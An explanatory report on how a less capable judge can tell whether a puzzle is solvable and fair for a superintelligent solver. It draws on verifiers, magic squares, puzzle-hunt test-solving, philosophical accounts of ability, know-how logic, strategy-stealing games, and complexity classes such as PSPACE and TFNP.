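# What makes a puzzle fair to a superintelligence: judging whether a far more capable agent could solve a task

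## What a puzzle is and how it can be unfair

A puzzle is a task that one party sets for another, with a goal definite enough that someone can tell when the solver has reached it. People who set puzzles usually know the answer, and they usually set them for solvers of roughly their own ability. When the solver is much more capable than anyone who can examine the puzzle beforehand, it is harder for the weaker party to judge whether the solver could do the task, how difficult it would be, and whether it is fair to set it. No single field studies this problem, but philosophers of ability, logicians, complexity theorists, decision theorists and designers of tests for AI systems have each worked on part of it.

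The *setter* is whoever poses the puzzle, and may or may not know a solution. The *solver* is the agent that receives it. The *judge* decides whether the puzzle is solvable and fair, and is usually less capable than the solver. Setter and judge can be the same person. This report focuses on solvers that are *superintelligences*, agents that greatly exceed the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. They still have finite time and memory and do not know everything, so there are puzzles they cannot solve.

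### Posing a puzzle without an answer

A person can pose a puzzle properly without knowing how to solve it. In *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation* (1962), the computer scientist John McCarthy complained that people confuse problems with procedures. He defined a problem by the criterion for accepting a proposed solution, and wrote that "one can understand a problem completely without having any method of solution". A procedure that applies such a criterion is a *verifier*.

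*Programming Puzzles* (Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset built on this idea. Each puzzle is a short Python program, f, and the solver must find an input that makes f return "True". In the full definition, a puzzle is a pair (f, x), where x is some input data, and an answer y is valid if f(y, x) = 1 within a fixed time. The time limit is needed because some candidate answers would make f loop forever. Changing x while keeping f gives another puzzle of the same form. Each such puzzle is an *instance*, and the family it comes from is a *task class*. The dataset held 397 task classes, from which the software could generate 32,932 instances.

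That definition doesn't mention an answer. Schuster and colleagues supplied reference solutions for 386 of the 397 task classes as a convenience, and left some of the others without one because none was known. One puzzle asks for a new cycle in the "3n + 1" process, which repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. Such a cycle would refute the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians generally believe. If they are right, the puzzle has no solution even though its verifier works, and Schuster and colleagues noted that no solver could then get full marks on their dataset.

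A solver with a verifier can at least start. In "The Puzzle Principle", a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky pointed out that a computer can attack any problem by trial and error if it can recognise success. One part of the program generates candidates and another tests them. Minsky's example is a machine that builds a bridge by trying every arrangement of boards and nails. He added that this is rarely practical, because if there are a thousand ways to attach two boards, there are perhaps a million ways to connect three and a billion to connect four.

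Besides being slow, a search may never end. In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956), McCarthy showed that a search through all the whole numbers will find a solution if there is one and will otherwise run forever. No general procedure can tell in advance which will happen. If the number of candidates is finite, the search will end, though it may take far longer than anyone would wait.

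### One magic square, spoiled in four ways

A small example shows what can go wrong. The task is to place the digits 1 to 9 in a three-by-three grid, using each digit once, so that every row, every column and both diagonals sum to 15. One answer, known as the Luo Shu square, has the rows 2 7 6, 9 5 1 and 4 3 8. *The algebraic geometry of 3-by-3 magic squares of squares* (Auel and Singer, 2026) dates this square to China nearly 3,000 years ago.

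The verifier only has to confirm that each digit appears once and that each of the eight lines adds up to 15. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to arrange the digits, and exactly eight of them pass. A judge can establish that number without trying them all. Four lines run through the centre cell, and together they total 60. They cover every outer cell once and the centre four times, so 60 equals 45 (the sum of all the digits) plus three times the centre, and the centre must be 5. The digit 1 cannot go in a corner, because a corner lies on three lines and only two pairs of the other digits, 5 with 9 and 6 with 8, add up to the 14 that each line would need. So 1 sits in the middle of a side, with 9 opposite it and 6 and 8 next to it. That leaves four choices of side and two orders for the 6 and the 8, and subtraction gives the remaining digits. All eight answers are rotations or reflections of one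 square, so OEIS's *Number of magic squares of order n*, an entry in an online catalogue of integer sequences, gives the count as 1 for this size, compared with 880 for four-by-four squares.

If the setter instead asks for lines that sum to 16, the puzzle is impossible for any solver, however capable. The three rows together contain every digit once, so they total 45, but three rows of 16 would total 48. The judge needs only addition to prove this. Other changes to the rules remove that easy proof. For example, the setter could require the nine entries to be different square numbers and allow any common sum. The verifier would be barely longer than before. Euler found a four-by-four square of this sort in 1770, but whether a three-by-three one exists has been an open question since the 18th century, and it was still open when Auel and Singer wrote in September 2026. Someone who sets this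 puzzle cannot say whether it is impossible, yet test designers have given unsolved mathematical problems to AI systems.

Next, suppose the setter goes back to 15 but asks the solver to name the magic square the setter is thinking of. A solution exists and the setter will recognise it, but the description fits eight squares equally well. If the setter picked at random, a solver with one guess succeeds one time in eight. Reasoning about the rules can't improve those odds, because the puzzle doesn't contain the three bits of information (2³ = 8) needed to identify the right square. If the choice wasn't random, reasoning about the setter might help. A solver that knew the setter had just been reading about the turtle, for example, would do better than chance. A solver allowed eight guesses is certain to succeed, because it can try every square.

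A puzzle has a different fault if the instructions ask for any magic square but the checker accepts only the one in the setter's notes. Seven of the eight correct answers then fail. The odds are the same as in the guessing game, where the solver knew it was guessing, but here the solver has done everything the instructions required. Schuster and colleagues avoid this by showing the solver the verifier, so that it can test its answer before submitting it. One of their puzzles asks for a piece of code that evaluates to itself. The researchers' own answer was 88 characters long, and the language model GPT-3 found a five-character one. A checker that accepted only the researchers' answer would have marked GPT-3's wrong.

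Checkers can also be too lax. If the checker for the magic square doesn't confirm that the digits are all different, a grid of nine fives passes, since every line sums to 15. This isn't unfair to the solver, but a pass is no longer evidence that the solver can construct a magic square. Schuster and colleagues automatically tested each puzzle for trivial solutions of this kind, such as small integers and common strings.

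Finally, the setter can leave the puzzle unchanged but allow too little time. With a ten-minute limit, a solver that tries one random arrangement per second, never repeating any, has a little over a 1% chance of finishing, because it needs about eleven hours on average. A person who has worked out that the centre is 5 can finish in a minute or two, and an ordinary computer can try all 362,880 arrangements almost instantly.

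So the time limit is the one fault of the four that the judge cannot assess without knowing something about the solver. A sum of 16 defeats everyone. A checker that holds one answer out of eight is just as wrong about a genius as about a child, and the secret square stays secret except so far as the setter is predictable. Greater ability does buy speed, and a limit that looks absurd to the judge may be generous to a superintelligence. (Decision theorists worry about a further kind of unfairness, in which the payoff depends on the algorithm that produced the answer and not on the answer.)

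### The puzzle-maker's promise

A verifier lets the solver confirm that it has finished, but doesn't guarantee that finishing is possible. People who solve puzzles for pleasure want that guarantee before they begin. In *Secrets of the MIT Mystery Hunt*, Gottlieb (1998) described it as part of an unwritten contract, in which the solver trusts the maker that the puzzle has no errors, that its difficulty label is right, and that it has a solution. Of these, Gottlieb wrote, the guarantee of a solution has the strongest psychological hold. Gottlieb had run the 1995 Mystery Hunt, a weekend-long contest of linked puzzles. Teams play the Hunt each January at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the winners write the next one.

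Some puzzle-makers build the promise into the definition. *What is a puzzle?*, by chaoticiak, defines a puzzle as a communication in which a human author hides an idea that the solver should be able to find. The author's existence is the promise that there is something to find. An open research problem has no author, so it is not a puzzle. One of the essay's examples is the Mertens conjecture of 1897, a claim about how far a certain erratic sum can stray from zero. Computers confirmed it for every case up to 10^16, but mathematicians disproved it in 1985, so anyone who had tried to prove it was attempting the impossible. The essay also excludes anything with several solutions, because the solver may then miss the author's idea. That would rule out the magic square. This stricter definition makes sense for entertainment, but it fits a superintelligent solver badly, because the solver may well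 reach the goal by a route that no author had in mind. Defining a puzzle by its verifier works better for such a solver, but the promise then has to come from something other than the definition.

Knowing a puzzle's solution does not make its author a good judge of whether others can solve it. An editor of the 2012 Hunt remarked that authors always think their puzzles are solvable, whether or not they are, because the path to the answer is obvious to the person who designed it. Gottlieb made a similar point about difficulty, which he said authors misjudge more because they know the technique than because they know the answer. When he needed one puzzle in the 1995 Hunt to be unquestionably easy, he adapted one from a magazine because he did not trust himself to write it.

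The remedy is test-solving, in which someone who has not seen the answer attempts the puzzle. Gottlieb reasoned that if the tester can solve it, so can the contestants. In a logic puzzle, the tester must also prove that the intended solution is the only one, and if the maker then changes the puzzle, a different person must test it again. Chen (2023) writes in *Mystery Hunt 2023* that the team that wrote the Hunt generally required two clean test-solves for every puzzle.

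These precautions sometimes fail even among people of similar ability. The 2023 Hunt was too hard. Chen, one of its writers, thought most of the individual puzzles he saw were defensible and blamed their average difficulty, which no tester could judge because nobody tested the whole Hunt. Testers can also mistake a sound puzzle for a broken one. Gottlieb recounts that before one Hunt, a faulty test-solve made the final stage look broken. The organisers made an unnecessary fix, which sent the leading team to a room that did not exist.

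In *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), 18 language models set each other puzzles in the format of Schuster and colleagues. The idea came from the mathematical duels of 16th-century Italy, in which a challenger had to be able to solve the problems he posed. A model must submit a solution with each puzzle it sets, and it loses the round if the solution fails, which sometimes happened even to the strongest models. This rule keeps out impossible puzzles. It also tends to limit the contest to puzzles that the setters can solve themselves, unless a setter starts from an answer and builds the puzzle around it. GPT-5.4, which came top, solved 98.9% of the valid puzzles that its opponents gave it.

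Neither safeguard is available when the setter has no solution and no tester is as capable as the solver. If a human tester succeeds, a superintelligence with the same information and time should succeed too, but this only helps with puzzles that humans can solve. The puzzles that would stretch a superintelligence are mostly ones that every human tester fails. A tester may fail because the puzzle has no answer, a clue is missing, the checker rejected the right answer, or the tester was too slow. The puzzle is fair to a stronger solver only in the last case, and a tester who gives up usually can't tell which case it was.

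The judge is left to guess what minds better than their own could do. Irpan (2023), in *A Prelude to the Inevitable Long Post About MIT Mystery Hunt 2023*, recalls making such a guess before the 2013 Hunt. Irpan, who was not yet 18, spent nine hours over a week test-solving a puzzle called Infinite Cryptogram, and reported that it seemed long but that a "real programmer" would surely need much less time. Irpan had at least finished the puzzle, and so knew it could be solved.

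## What it means to say that an agent can solve a puzzle

Irpan's remark about a "real programmer" was a guess about what another agent could do, and "could" can mean several different things. Schwarz (2020) illustrates the difference with an example in *Ability and possibility*. Maisy wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination, which is 448-961-5237. She is physically able to dial those ten digits, and nothing prevents her from doing so. If she did, the safe would open, yet most people would say that she can't open it.

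Somebody who calls a puzzle solvable may mean any of the following:

- A solution exists. Some combination opens the safe.
- Some procedure outputs the solution. A program could print 448-961-5237.
- This agent could find the solution. Starting from what she knows, and with the time and tries she has, Maisy would arrive at the right combination.
- This agent knows how to solve it. Maisy already has a method that she knows will work.

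In Schwarz's example, Maisy doesn't know how to open a safe, even though it has a combination and a program could print it. Whether she could find the combination depends partly on the lock, since she will eventually find it if she can try as often as she likes. Most solvers start a puzzle without knowing how to solve it, so a judge who calls a puzzle solvable for a superintelligence usually means that the superintelligence could find the solution. Philosophers have had a lot of trouble saying what "could" means here.

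### Ability as possibility

The simplest theory treats ability as a kind of possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the general form of this "modal analysis": an agent has the ability to do A if and only if the agent does A in some possible world that meets condition C. A possible world is a complete way that things could have gone, and C lists the facts to hold fixed. Suppose someone has stolen Jane's bicycle. Jane can ride her bicycle if C covers only her training and her muscles, but not if C also covers the theft.

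Condition C also helps distinguish general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player has the general ability to serve even when miles from any court, and also has the specific ability when standing at the service line with a ball and a racquet. Similarly, a superintelligence that is good at codes has a general ability, while deciphering a particular message from a given amount of text by Friday requires a specific one.

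On the modal analysis, Maisy can open the safe because there is a possible world in which she dials the right digits, 448-961-5237. Holding more facts fixed doesn't avoid this result, because a condition that excludes every world in which she dials those digits would also make it false that she can dial them, and she plainly can.

In 1975 the philosopher Anthony Kenny raised two objections to the modal analysis, which treats ability as a kind of possibility. The first concerns a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. Hitting it was possible, since the player did it, but the player doesn't have the ability to hit it. The second concerns a pack of cards. Kenny could pick out, on request, a card that was either red or black, but he couldn't pick out a red card on request, or a black one. Any world in which he picks a red-or-black card is one in which he picks a red card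 or one in which he picks a black card, so the modal analysis gives him at least one of the two abilities he lacks. A defender can answer the darts objection by adopting a weaker logic, in which doing something doesn't imply being able to do it. The card objection is harder to answer, because the step from "possibly red or black" to "possibly red, or possibly black" is valid in even the weakest standard logic of possibility. Kenny concluded that ability isn't a kind of possibility.

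The darts player resembles a solver who guesses a puzzle's answer correctly, and the pack of cards is a small version of Maisy's safe. She can certainly dial one of the ten billion combinations, but she can't dial the right one on request.

One reply, from Mark Brown in 1988, keeps possible worlds but requires success across a set of them. Reaching for the top card produces a red or black card in every world that might result, but a red card in only some of them, so the agent cannot draw a red card in the required sense. Another reply, which goes back to Hume, replaces possibility with a conditional, on which an agent can do A when it would do A if it tried. This gives the right verdict on Maisy, who would almost certainly fail. But it gives the wrong verdict when she would succeed by luck. If 448-961-5237 happened to be the first combination she would try, the conditional would be true of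 her even though she would have no idea how to open the safe. The conditional is also wrong about a good golfer who misses an easy putt, since she presumably had the ability to make it.

The golfer example suggests that ability depends on how often an agent succeeds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of Romy Jaster's "success view", an agent has the ability to do something if it succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to do it. By this standard, the golfer has the ability and the darts player doesn't. Applying the view requires deciding which situations are relevant and what proportion is high enough.

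Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, keep the conditional but apply it to the actions available to the agent. On their account, an agent can do A if some available action would result in A if the agent tried it, and which actions are available depends on what the agent knows. In their main example, which is close to a puzzle, Lizzie faces a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize, and she may press only one. Asked without further context whether she can win, people are inclined to say that she can't, which Mandelkern and colleagues attribute to her not knowing which button to press. They also imagine the buttons in the cockpit of a falling aeroplane, where one turns on the autopilot and the rest ignite the fuel. If the crew asked whether anyone could turn on the autopilot and Lizzie answered "I can!", they would rightly be angry with her afterwards. Yet she can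 press any one of the buttons, and one of them is the winner, so it seems to follow that she can win. Mandelkern and colleagues think that people who hear this argument feel compelled to accept it, and that they can reasonably retract their earlier answer.

An onlooker who knew the answer could also truthfully say that Lizzie can win and just has to press the seventh button. Mandelkern and colleagues call this the objective reading of "can", which depends on all the facts, and contrast it with the subjective reading, which depends only on what the agent knows. Puzzle setters know the answer, as the onlooker does, which may be part of why they think their puzzles are always solvable.

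Schwarz also finds two readings in such sentences, but distinguishes them differently. An agent can do something *effectively* if it can do something that amounts to it, whether or not it knows this. Maisy can effectively open the safe, which Schwarz calls trivial because almost anyone can turn a dial. An agent can do something *transparently* if, roughly, it can do it just by deciding to. Kenny could transparently draw a red-or-black card but not a red one, so the modal analysis still holds if "draws a red card" means "transparently draws a red card". Schwarz doubts that the difference depends only on which information the speaker takes into account. "If the combination is 448-961-5237, then Maisy can open the safe" still sounds false, because stating the combination in an if-clause doesn't mean that Maisy knows it.

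Schwarz qualifies the transparent sense so that an agent need only know what would work if anything would. This matters for puzzles that may have no answer. In Schwarz's example, Dotty is in a room with one door, which she wrongly believes is locked. She can open it, even though she doesn't expect to succeed. A solver with a verifier, a finite list of candidates and unlimited time is in the same position. It may suspect that the puzzle is impossible, but it knows that trying every candidate will find a solution if there is one. Schwarz then changes the example so that the room has three doors, only one of them unlocked, and an alarm that locks it if Dotty tries a wrong door first. Now she can get out only by luck, as can a solver that has too few tries to test every candidate.

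### Knowing that a strategy exists and knowing one

Logicians have precisely defined the difference between knowing that a winning move exists and knowing which move wins. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (Belardinelli, 2014) describes a two-player game in which player A secretly chooses 0 or 1, and then player B chooses 0 or 1. A wins if the numbers match, and B wins if they differ. On B's turn, B knows that one of the two numbers will win, but not which one.

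With K for "B knows that" and ∃y for "there is a move y such that", and leaving out the symbols for time and for A's choice, the two claims are:

K ∃y (y wins), which is true

∃y K (y wins), which is false

The two formulas contain the same symbols in a different order. The first is true if there is a winning move in each of the situations that B can't tell apart, even if the move differs from one situation to the next. The second requires a single move that wins in all of them. Logicians call the first kind of knowledge *de dicto* and the second *de re*. Belardinelli points out that *de dicto* knowledge doesn't guarantee that a player can carry out a winning strategy.

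Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, built a logic with separate symbols for "a strategy exists", "the agent knows that" and "the agent knows how". In their opening example, a traveller reaches a fork with a sign stating that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, but not which is which. She knows that she has a strategy for reaching prosperity, but she doesn't know how to get there. They define an agent as *knowing how* to reach a goal if a single strategy reaches it from every situation that the agent can't distinguish from its own. Knowing how in this sense implies knowing that a strategy exists, but not the reverse.

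An agent can know how to reach a goal without knowing what situation it is in. If the traveller might be at either of two forks and the left-hand road leads to prosperity at both, she knows how to get there. Exhaustive search is similar. "Dial every combination in numerical order until the door opens" is a single strategy that opens every safe Maisy might be facing, so with unlimited tries she knows how to open hers. With one try, each of her strategies opens exactly one of the ten billion possible safes, so she doesn't know how to open hers, though she is just as clever. A searcher also has to keep track of where it is in the search. Naumov and Tao's agents remember only what their current situation records, and one of their examples is an agent that would know which way to go if it remembered its own last move. Maisy could keep track by reading the last combination off the dial.

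The same idea applies to questions. In Wang, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Inquisitive Logic as an Epistemic Logic of Knowing How*, an agent knows how to prove a statement if there is a proof that the agent knows to be a proof of it. Knowing how to resolve "A or B" requires knowing how to resolve A or knowing how to resolve B. Kenny's ability to draw a red-or-black card doesn't break down in this way, because drawing a card doesn't require him to settle its colour in advance. But if the question is whether the top card is red or black, he knows that it is one or the other and can't resolve it until he looks. Mathematicians were in this position over the three-by-three magic square of squares when Auel and Singer wrote. They knew that there either was one or wasn't, and did not know how to prove either. (Sometimes a mathematician can prove that a solution exists without being able to produce it.)

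### The program that prints the answer

Defining a solvable puzzle as one that some possible agent could solve is almost empty, although it spares a weaker judge from having to say exactly how a superintelligence would go about the puzzle. If a puzzle has an answer that someone could write down, some program just prints that answer. The program takes no skill to run and doesn't read the puzzle. So, for a single instance, "some procedure outputs the solution" means no more than "a solution exists".

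This also applies to open questions, such as whether a three-by-three magic square of squares exists. Someone who writes one program that prints "yes" and another that prints "no" has written a correct program but, like player B, can't say which one it is.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* says that any theory of ability should avoid giving agents too many abilities, and rejects the view that an agent can do anything that it is possible for someone to do. The test "some agent could solve it" is too permissive in the same way, because every puzzle that has a solution would pass. There are three obvious ways to repair this test.

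One approach is to exclude agents that already had the answer. This rule is hard to state precisely, because a program can contain the answer in disguise, for example as a number that it doubles before printing. Searching the program for the answer won't settle the matter, because a legitimate solver may also have everything it needs to determine the answer once it has read the puzzle. How the answer got there seems to matter. But a rule that excludes agents that were told the answer still admits agents that were lucky. Suppose a safe has a million possible combinations, and someone builds a million agents, each of which starts with a different one. Nobody has told any of them the right combination, but one of them opens the safe on its first try.

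A second repair is to require success across a task class. This removes flukes, because the agent that was lucky with one safe will fail with nearly all the others. Mandelkern and colleagues treat general ability the same way, requiring the agent to have the specific ability in a suitable proportion of normal circumstances. But if the class is finite, an agent can still succeed by storing a long enough list of answers. The dataset of Schuster and colleagues could generate 32,932 instances, and a program could store an answer to each of the solvable ones. So the class has to be too large to store, or the examiner has to draw the instances after the agent is complete. An infinite class rules out lists, but for some infinite classes no program is right about every instance.

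Another difficulty with task classes is that every instance belongs to many of them. The magic square with lines that sum to 15 is a three-by-three magic square, a magic square, and a puzzle about arranging digits. An agent might do well in one of these classes and badly in another. An unsolved problem in mathematics may not belong to any class in which agents have a record of success. Reliability may also be the wrong requirement. Schwarz notes that Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in under 10 seconds (or could until recently) even though he couldn't do it just after waking up or on an aeroplane, so success under a few rather special conditions is enough. The same is true of a puzzle with a trustworthy verifier, because a solver needs to find a proof only once.

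The definition still needs to specify the agent's information, its resources and a required probability of success. An agent can then solve an instance if, given what it has been able to learn and its limits on time, memory and tries, it would reach a solution with at least that probability. If success must be certain and the agent has one fixed method, this comes close to requiring that the method work in every situation the agent can't tell apart from its own. A lower required probability allows for solvers like the golfer.

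This works well for the safe, because an agent built to dial 448-961-5237 succeeds in only one of the ten billion situations that Maisy can't tell apart. But it doesn't rule out the printing program when the answer is a matter of mathematics, because the digits of π are the same in every possible situation and a program that prints them is always right. The only way to exclude that program is to choose the agent before choosing the puzzle. The order of the quantifiers matters again here, since "for every solvable puzzle there is an agent that solves it" is trivially true, while "there is an agent that solves every puzzle of this kind" may be false, or true and very hard to establish. A judge who says that a superintelligence could solve a puzzle must mean a superintelligence that somebody could have described before anyone wrote the puzzle.

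### Three tries at a million combinations

A smaller safe shows how much depends on information and how much on resources. Suppose that the combination has six digits, so that there are a million possibilities, and that the owner picked one at random. If there is no limit on tries, any patient agent will open the safe. At one try every ten seconds it needs at most 116 days, and about half that on average. A more capable agent might dial faster, but no cleverness is necessary. (Maisy's ten-digit safe could take more than 3,000 years at the same speed. She would know how to open it all the same, but would be unlikely to live long enough.)

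Now suppose that the lock jams after three wrong tries, that there are no clues, and that all million combinations are equally likely. A failed try tells the agent only that one combination is wrong. As long as the agent never repeats a combination, its chance of opening the lock is 3 in 1,000,000, whether it chooses at random or follows a plan. This chance is the same for a child and a superintelligence. With n tries the chance is n in a million, so an agent needs 500,000 tries to have an even chance.

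In this case a weak judge can set an exact limit on a far stronger solver's chance of success by counting possibilities, without understanding how the solver thinks. But the limit holds only if there are no clues. If the safe has a keypad and six of the keys are worn, the combination is probably some ordering of those six digits. There are 720 orderings, so three tries would succeed 1 time in 240. If the owner chose a date, there are only about 36,500 candidates. A more capable agent is more likely to notice such clues, and a judge who has missed them will set the limit too low.

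Finally, suppose there are still only three tries, but a note on the safe says the combination is the first six digits of π after the decimal point. An agent that has never learned those digits doesn't know the combination either. Schwarz describes a similar character, Cyril, who can pronounce every numeral but can't recite the first ten digits of π. Schwarz groups him with Maisy as someone who lacks information. But the difference between them matters for a puzzle, because with a method, pencil and paper, and enough time, Cyril could work out the digits (141592), while Maisy couldn't work out her combination however long she thought about it.

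A judge can tell the two kinds of ignorance apart by asking whether the answer could have been different while everything available to the solver stayed the same. The owner of Maisy's safe could have chosen another combination without changing anything she can observe, so only more information will help her or any other solver who lacks it. The secret magic square was a puzzle of this sort. The digits of π could not have been different, so more thinking is enough in principle, and a superintelligence may have a very large advantage. Many puzzles mix the two. With the worn keypad, reasoning reduces a million combinations to 720, and then the solver needs luck or another clue.

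Know-how logics model only the ignorance that information removes. In Naumov and Tao's system, one of the rules of inference implies that every agent knows every theorem. Since "dial 141592" works in every situation that Cyril can't tell apart from his own, he counts as knowing how to open the safe with the note. In fact he doesn't know how, and a superintelligence wouldn't either if the calculation were long enough, because its time and memory are finite. But because the logic ignores these constraints, it is useful for setting upper limits on what a solver can do. If no single strategy works in all the situations that fit the clues, no solver with only those clues can be certain of success, however capable it is. If there is such a strategy, the judge still has to find out whether the solver could discover it in the time available.

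## Knowing that a solution exists without having it

A judge can be certain that a puzzle has a solution without being able to produce one. Mathematicians call a proof *nonconstructive* if it shows that something exists without identifying it. One of the shortest such proofs is about the game of Chomp.

### A game that the first player can always win

Two players share a rectangular chocolate bar whose top-right square is poisoned. They take turns eating one of the remaining squares, along with all the others that are neither above it nor to its right. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses.

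On a bar two squares high and three wide, Ann moves first and eats only the bottom left-hand square, leaving three squares in the top row and two in the bottom. She then ends every turn with the top row one square longer than the bottom row. If Ben eats both squares left in the bottom row, Ann eats two from the top row, and only the poisoned one remains. If he instead eats the leftmost square of the top row, each row has two, and Ann eats the leftmost square of the bottom row. Every move Ben makes breaks this pattern and Ann can always restore it, so he eventually has to eat the poisoned square.

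The same opening loses on a three-by-three bar. Ben replies by choosing the centre, which leaves only the top row and the right-hand column, joined at the poisoned square. Each time Ann eats from one arm, Ben eats the same number of squares from the other, until Ann has only the poisoned square left. However, Ann could have chosen the centre on her first turn and left Ben with the same L-shape.

This strategy-stealing argument works on every bar with more than one square. Chomp always ends, and never in a draw, so in every position one of the players can force a win. Suppose Ann opens by eating only the bottom left-hand square. If Ben has no winning reply, her opening wins. If he has one, call the square he chooses s. Opening with s would also have removed the bottom left-hand square, so Ann could have opened with s and left Ben the same position that his reply leaves her, in which the player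 to move loses. So either the bottom left-hand square or s is a winning opening for Ann.

Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, trace this type of argument to John Nash, who used it in 1952 for the board game Hex. The argument works for a 100-by-100 bar as well as for a two-by-three one, but Ann's knowledge of the large bar is only *de dicto*, meaning she knows that some opening wins but not which one. She could find it by working backwards through every position. The edge of the uneaten chocolate is always a staircase, so a ten-by-ten bar has about 185,000 positions, which a computer can search easily, but a 100-by-100 bar has about 9 × 10^58. Even if someone told her the right opening, she would have no quick way to check it, because she would need a good reply to everything Ben might do next.

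### How hard the winning move is to find

A clever shortcut might make the backward search unnecessary. Bodwin and Grossman asked whether strategy-stealing always provides one, and proved that it almost certainly doesn't. Their result uses two classes of problem, P and PSPACE. P contains the problems that an algorithm can decide in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in PSPACE.

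Bodwin and Grossman proved that finding a winning move is PSPACE-complete for two classes of games in which strategy-stealing applies.

One class is *minimum poset games*. A poset, or partially ordered set, is a collection in which some elements rank below others and some pairs have no ranking. Players take turns removing an element and everything below it, and a player with nothing left to remove loses. The poset has a minimum if one element ranks below all the others. Chomp without its poisoned square is one such game, with the bottom left square as the minimum.

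The proof for this class starts with any poset game, with or without a minimum, and adds a new element, m, below all the others. By strategy-stealing, the first player is certain to win the enlarged game. If she opens by taking m alone, her opponent moves first in the original game, so taking m wins exactly when the first player would have lost the original game. In that case, no other opening wins, because every other opening also removes m and leaves a position that she could have reached by a losing move in the original game. Anyone who can find a winning move in the enlarged game can therefore tell who wins the original, a problem that earlier work had shown to be PSPACE-complete.

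The other class is *symmetric Maker-Maker games*. Players take turns to claim elements of a finite set, and the first to claim all of one of their own winning combinations wins. The game is symmetric if the two players' combinations are the same up to relabelling. Examples are noughts and crosses and Hex, in which each player colours hexagons to connect two opposite sides of the board. The second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it too, and an extra claimed element never hurts. Noughts and crosses is a draw under perfect play, but Hex has no draws, so the first player has a winning strategy. Bodwin and Grossman showed that finding the winning opening is hard even in games where draws are impossible. They built a new game from two copies of a partly filled Hex board and two extra elements, r and b, so that claiming b is a winning opening exactly when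 Blue would win on the original board.

Neither theorem covers Chomp or Hex played from the usual start. The hard games in a class may not include the famous ones, and some are easy. In one Maker-Maker game, players claim links in a network that joins every point to every other, and try to form a fully connected group of a given size. If the network is large enough, the first player wins with any opening, because all the links are alike. In Chomp, the input is just the height and width of the bar, and Bodwin and Grossman explain that proving PSPACE-hardness for such a sparse family of instances would be a breakthrough in complexity theory. They left open whether a fast method exists. A judge who sets the task "find the winning opening on a 100-by-100 bar" knows that an answer exists, but not whether a superintelligence would need an enormous search or one good idea to find it.

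Puzzles that ask for the best of finitely many options also have an answer that certainly exists but no obvious way to check it. For example, there must be a shortest round trip through any list of towns. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a case with 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units in March 2003. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528. Proving that Helsgaun's route was the shortest took until May 2004, fourteen months after he found it, and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer.

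### Guaranteed solutions that are easy to check

The complexity class TFNP ("total function NP") consists of the NP search problems in which every instance has at least one solution. A search problem belongs to NP if the length of its solutions is at most polynomial in the length of the puzzle and a verifier can check each solution in polynomial time. Most task classes include impossible instances, so the judge needs a rule to separate them from the solvable ones, like the rule for river-crossing puzzles.

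The guarantee usually comes from a counting argument called the pigeonhole principle. If there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. Take a circuit that turns every string of 300 bits into a string of 299 bits. There are twice as many inputs as possible outputs, so at least two inputs must give the same output, and the puzzle is to find such a pair. The judge can check an answer by running the circuit twice, but finding one may be much harder. If the circuit scrambles its input thoroughly, a solver that tries random strings will need about 10^45 of them before two outputs match. But if the circuit merely deletes the last bit, a solver that reads its design can answer at once.

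Parity arguments rely on the fact that in any network the number of points with an odd number of links is even, because each link has two ends. Suppose that exactly three roads leave every town on a map, each to a different town, and that the setter supplies a round trip that visits every town once. The puzzle is to find another such trip. There always is one, and the proof also provides a way to look for it:

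1. Pick a town A and drop the road by which the known trip returns to it. This leaves a route that starts at A and visits every town.
2. The last town on the route has two roads that the route doesn't use. Follow one that doesn't lead to A. It reaches some earlier town, Y.
3. Delete the road by which the route used to leave Y. The result is a new route from A through every town, with a different last town.
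4. Repeat from the new last town, without undoing the change just made.

We can treat each route as a point and link two routes if one such change turns one into the other. A route normally has two links, one for each unused road at its last town. It has only one link if one of those roads leads back to A, in which case adding that road completes a round trip. The known trip is therefore one end of a chain, and the chain must have another end, which is a different round trip. A solver that follows the chain will reach it, but on some maps the chain's length grows exponentially with the number of towns.

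The judge knows that a solver with unlimited time would succeed at a TFNP puzzle, so the remaining doubt is about speed. The guarantee also limits how hard the puzzle can be. If some TFNP problem were as hard as the hardest problems in NP, a solver could translate every puzzle with a fast verifier into one guaranteed to have a solution. A solution to the guaranteed puzzle would then show whether the original had a solution, so every impossible puzzle with a fast verifier would have a short, checkable proof of its impossibility. Few complexity theorists expect that to be true.

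### Choosing the solution first

A setter who picks the answer before writing the puzzle knows that a solution exists without needing a theorem to prove it. The best-known example is the RSA encryption system. *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that an RSA key comes from multiplying two large secret primes, and that recovering the primes from the product is exceptionally hard. A setter with an ordinary computer can make such a puzzle in a moment but can't solve it without a record of the primes. Cryptographers call such an answer a *planted* solution. Every whole number has only one set of prime factors, so the puzzle has only one correct answer.

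A judge who never saw the primes can still confirm that a number has factors to find. If N is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. For 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime and must have smaller factors (7 and 13), although the calculation doesn't show what they are. Computers can test numbers with hundreds of digits this way. A few composite numbers also leave a remainder of 1, but slower tests can identify them.

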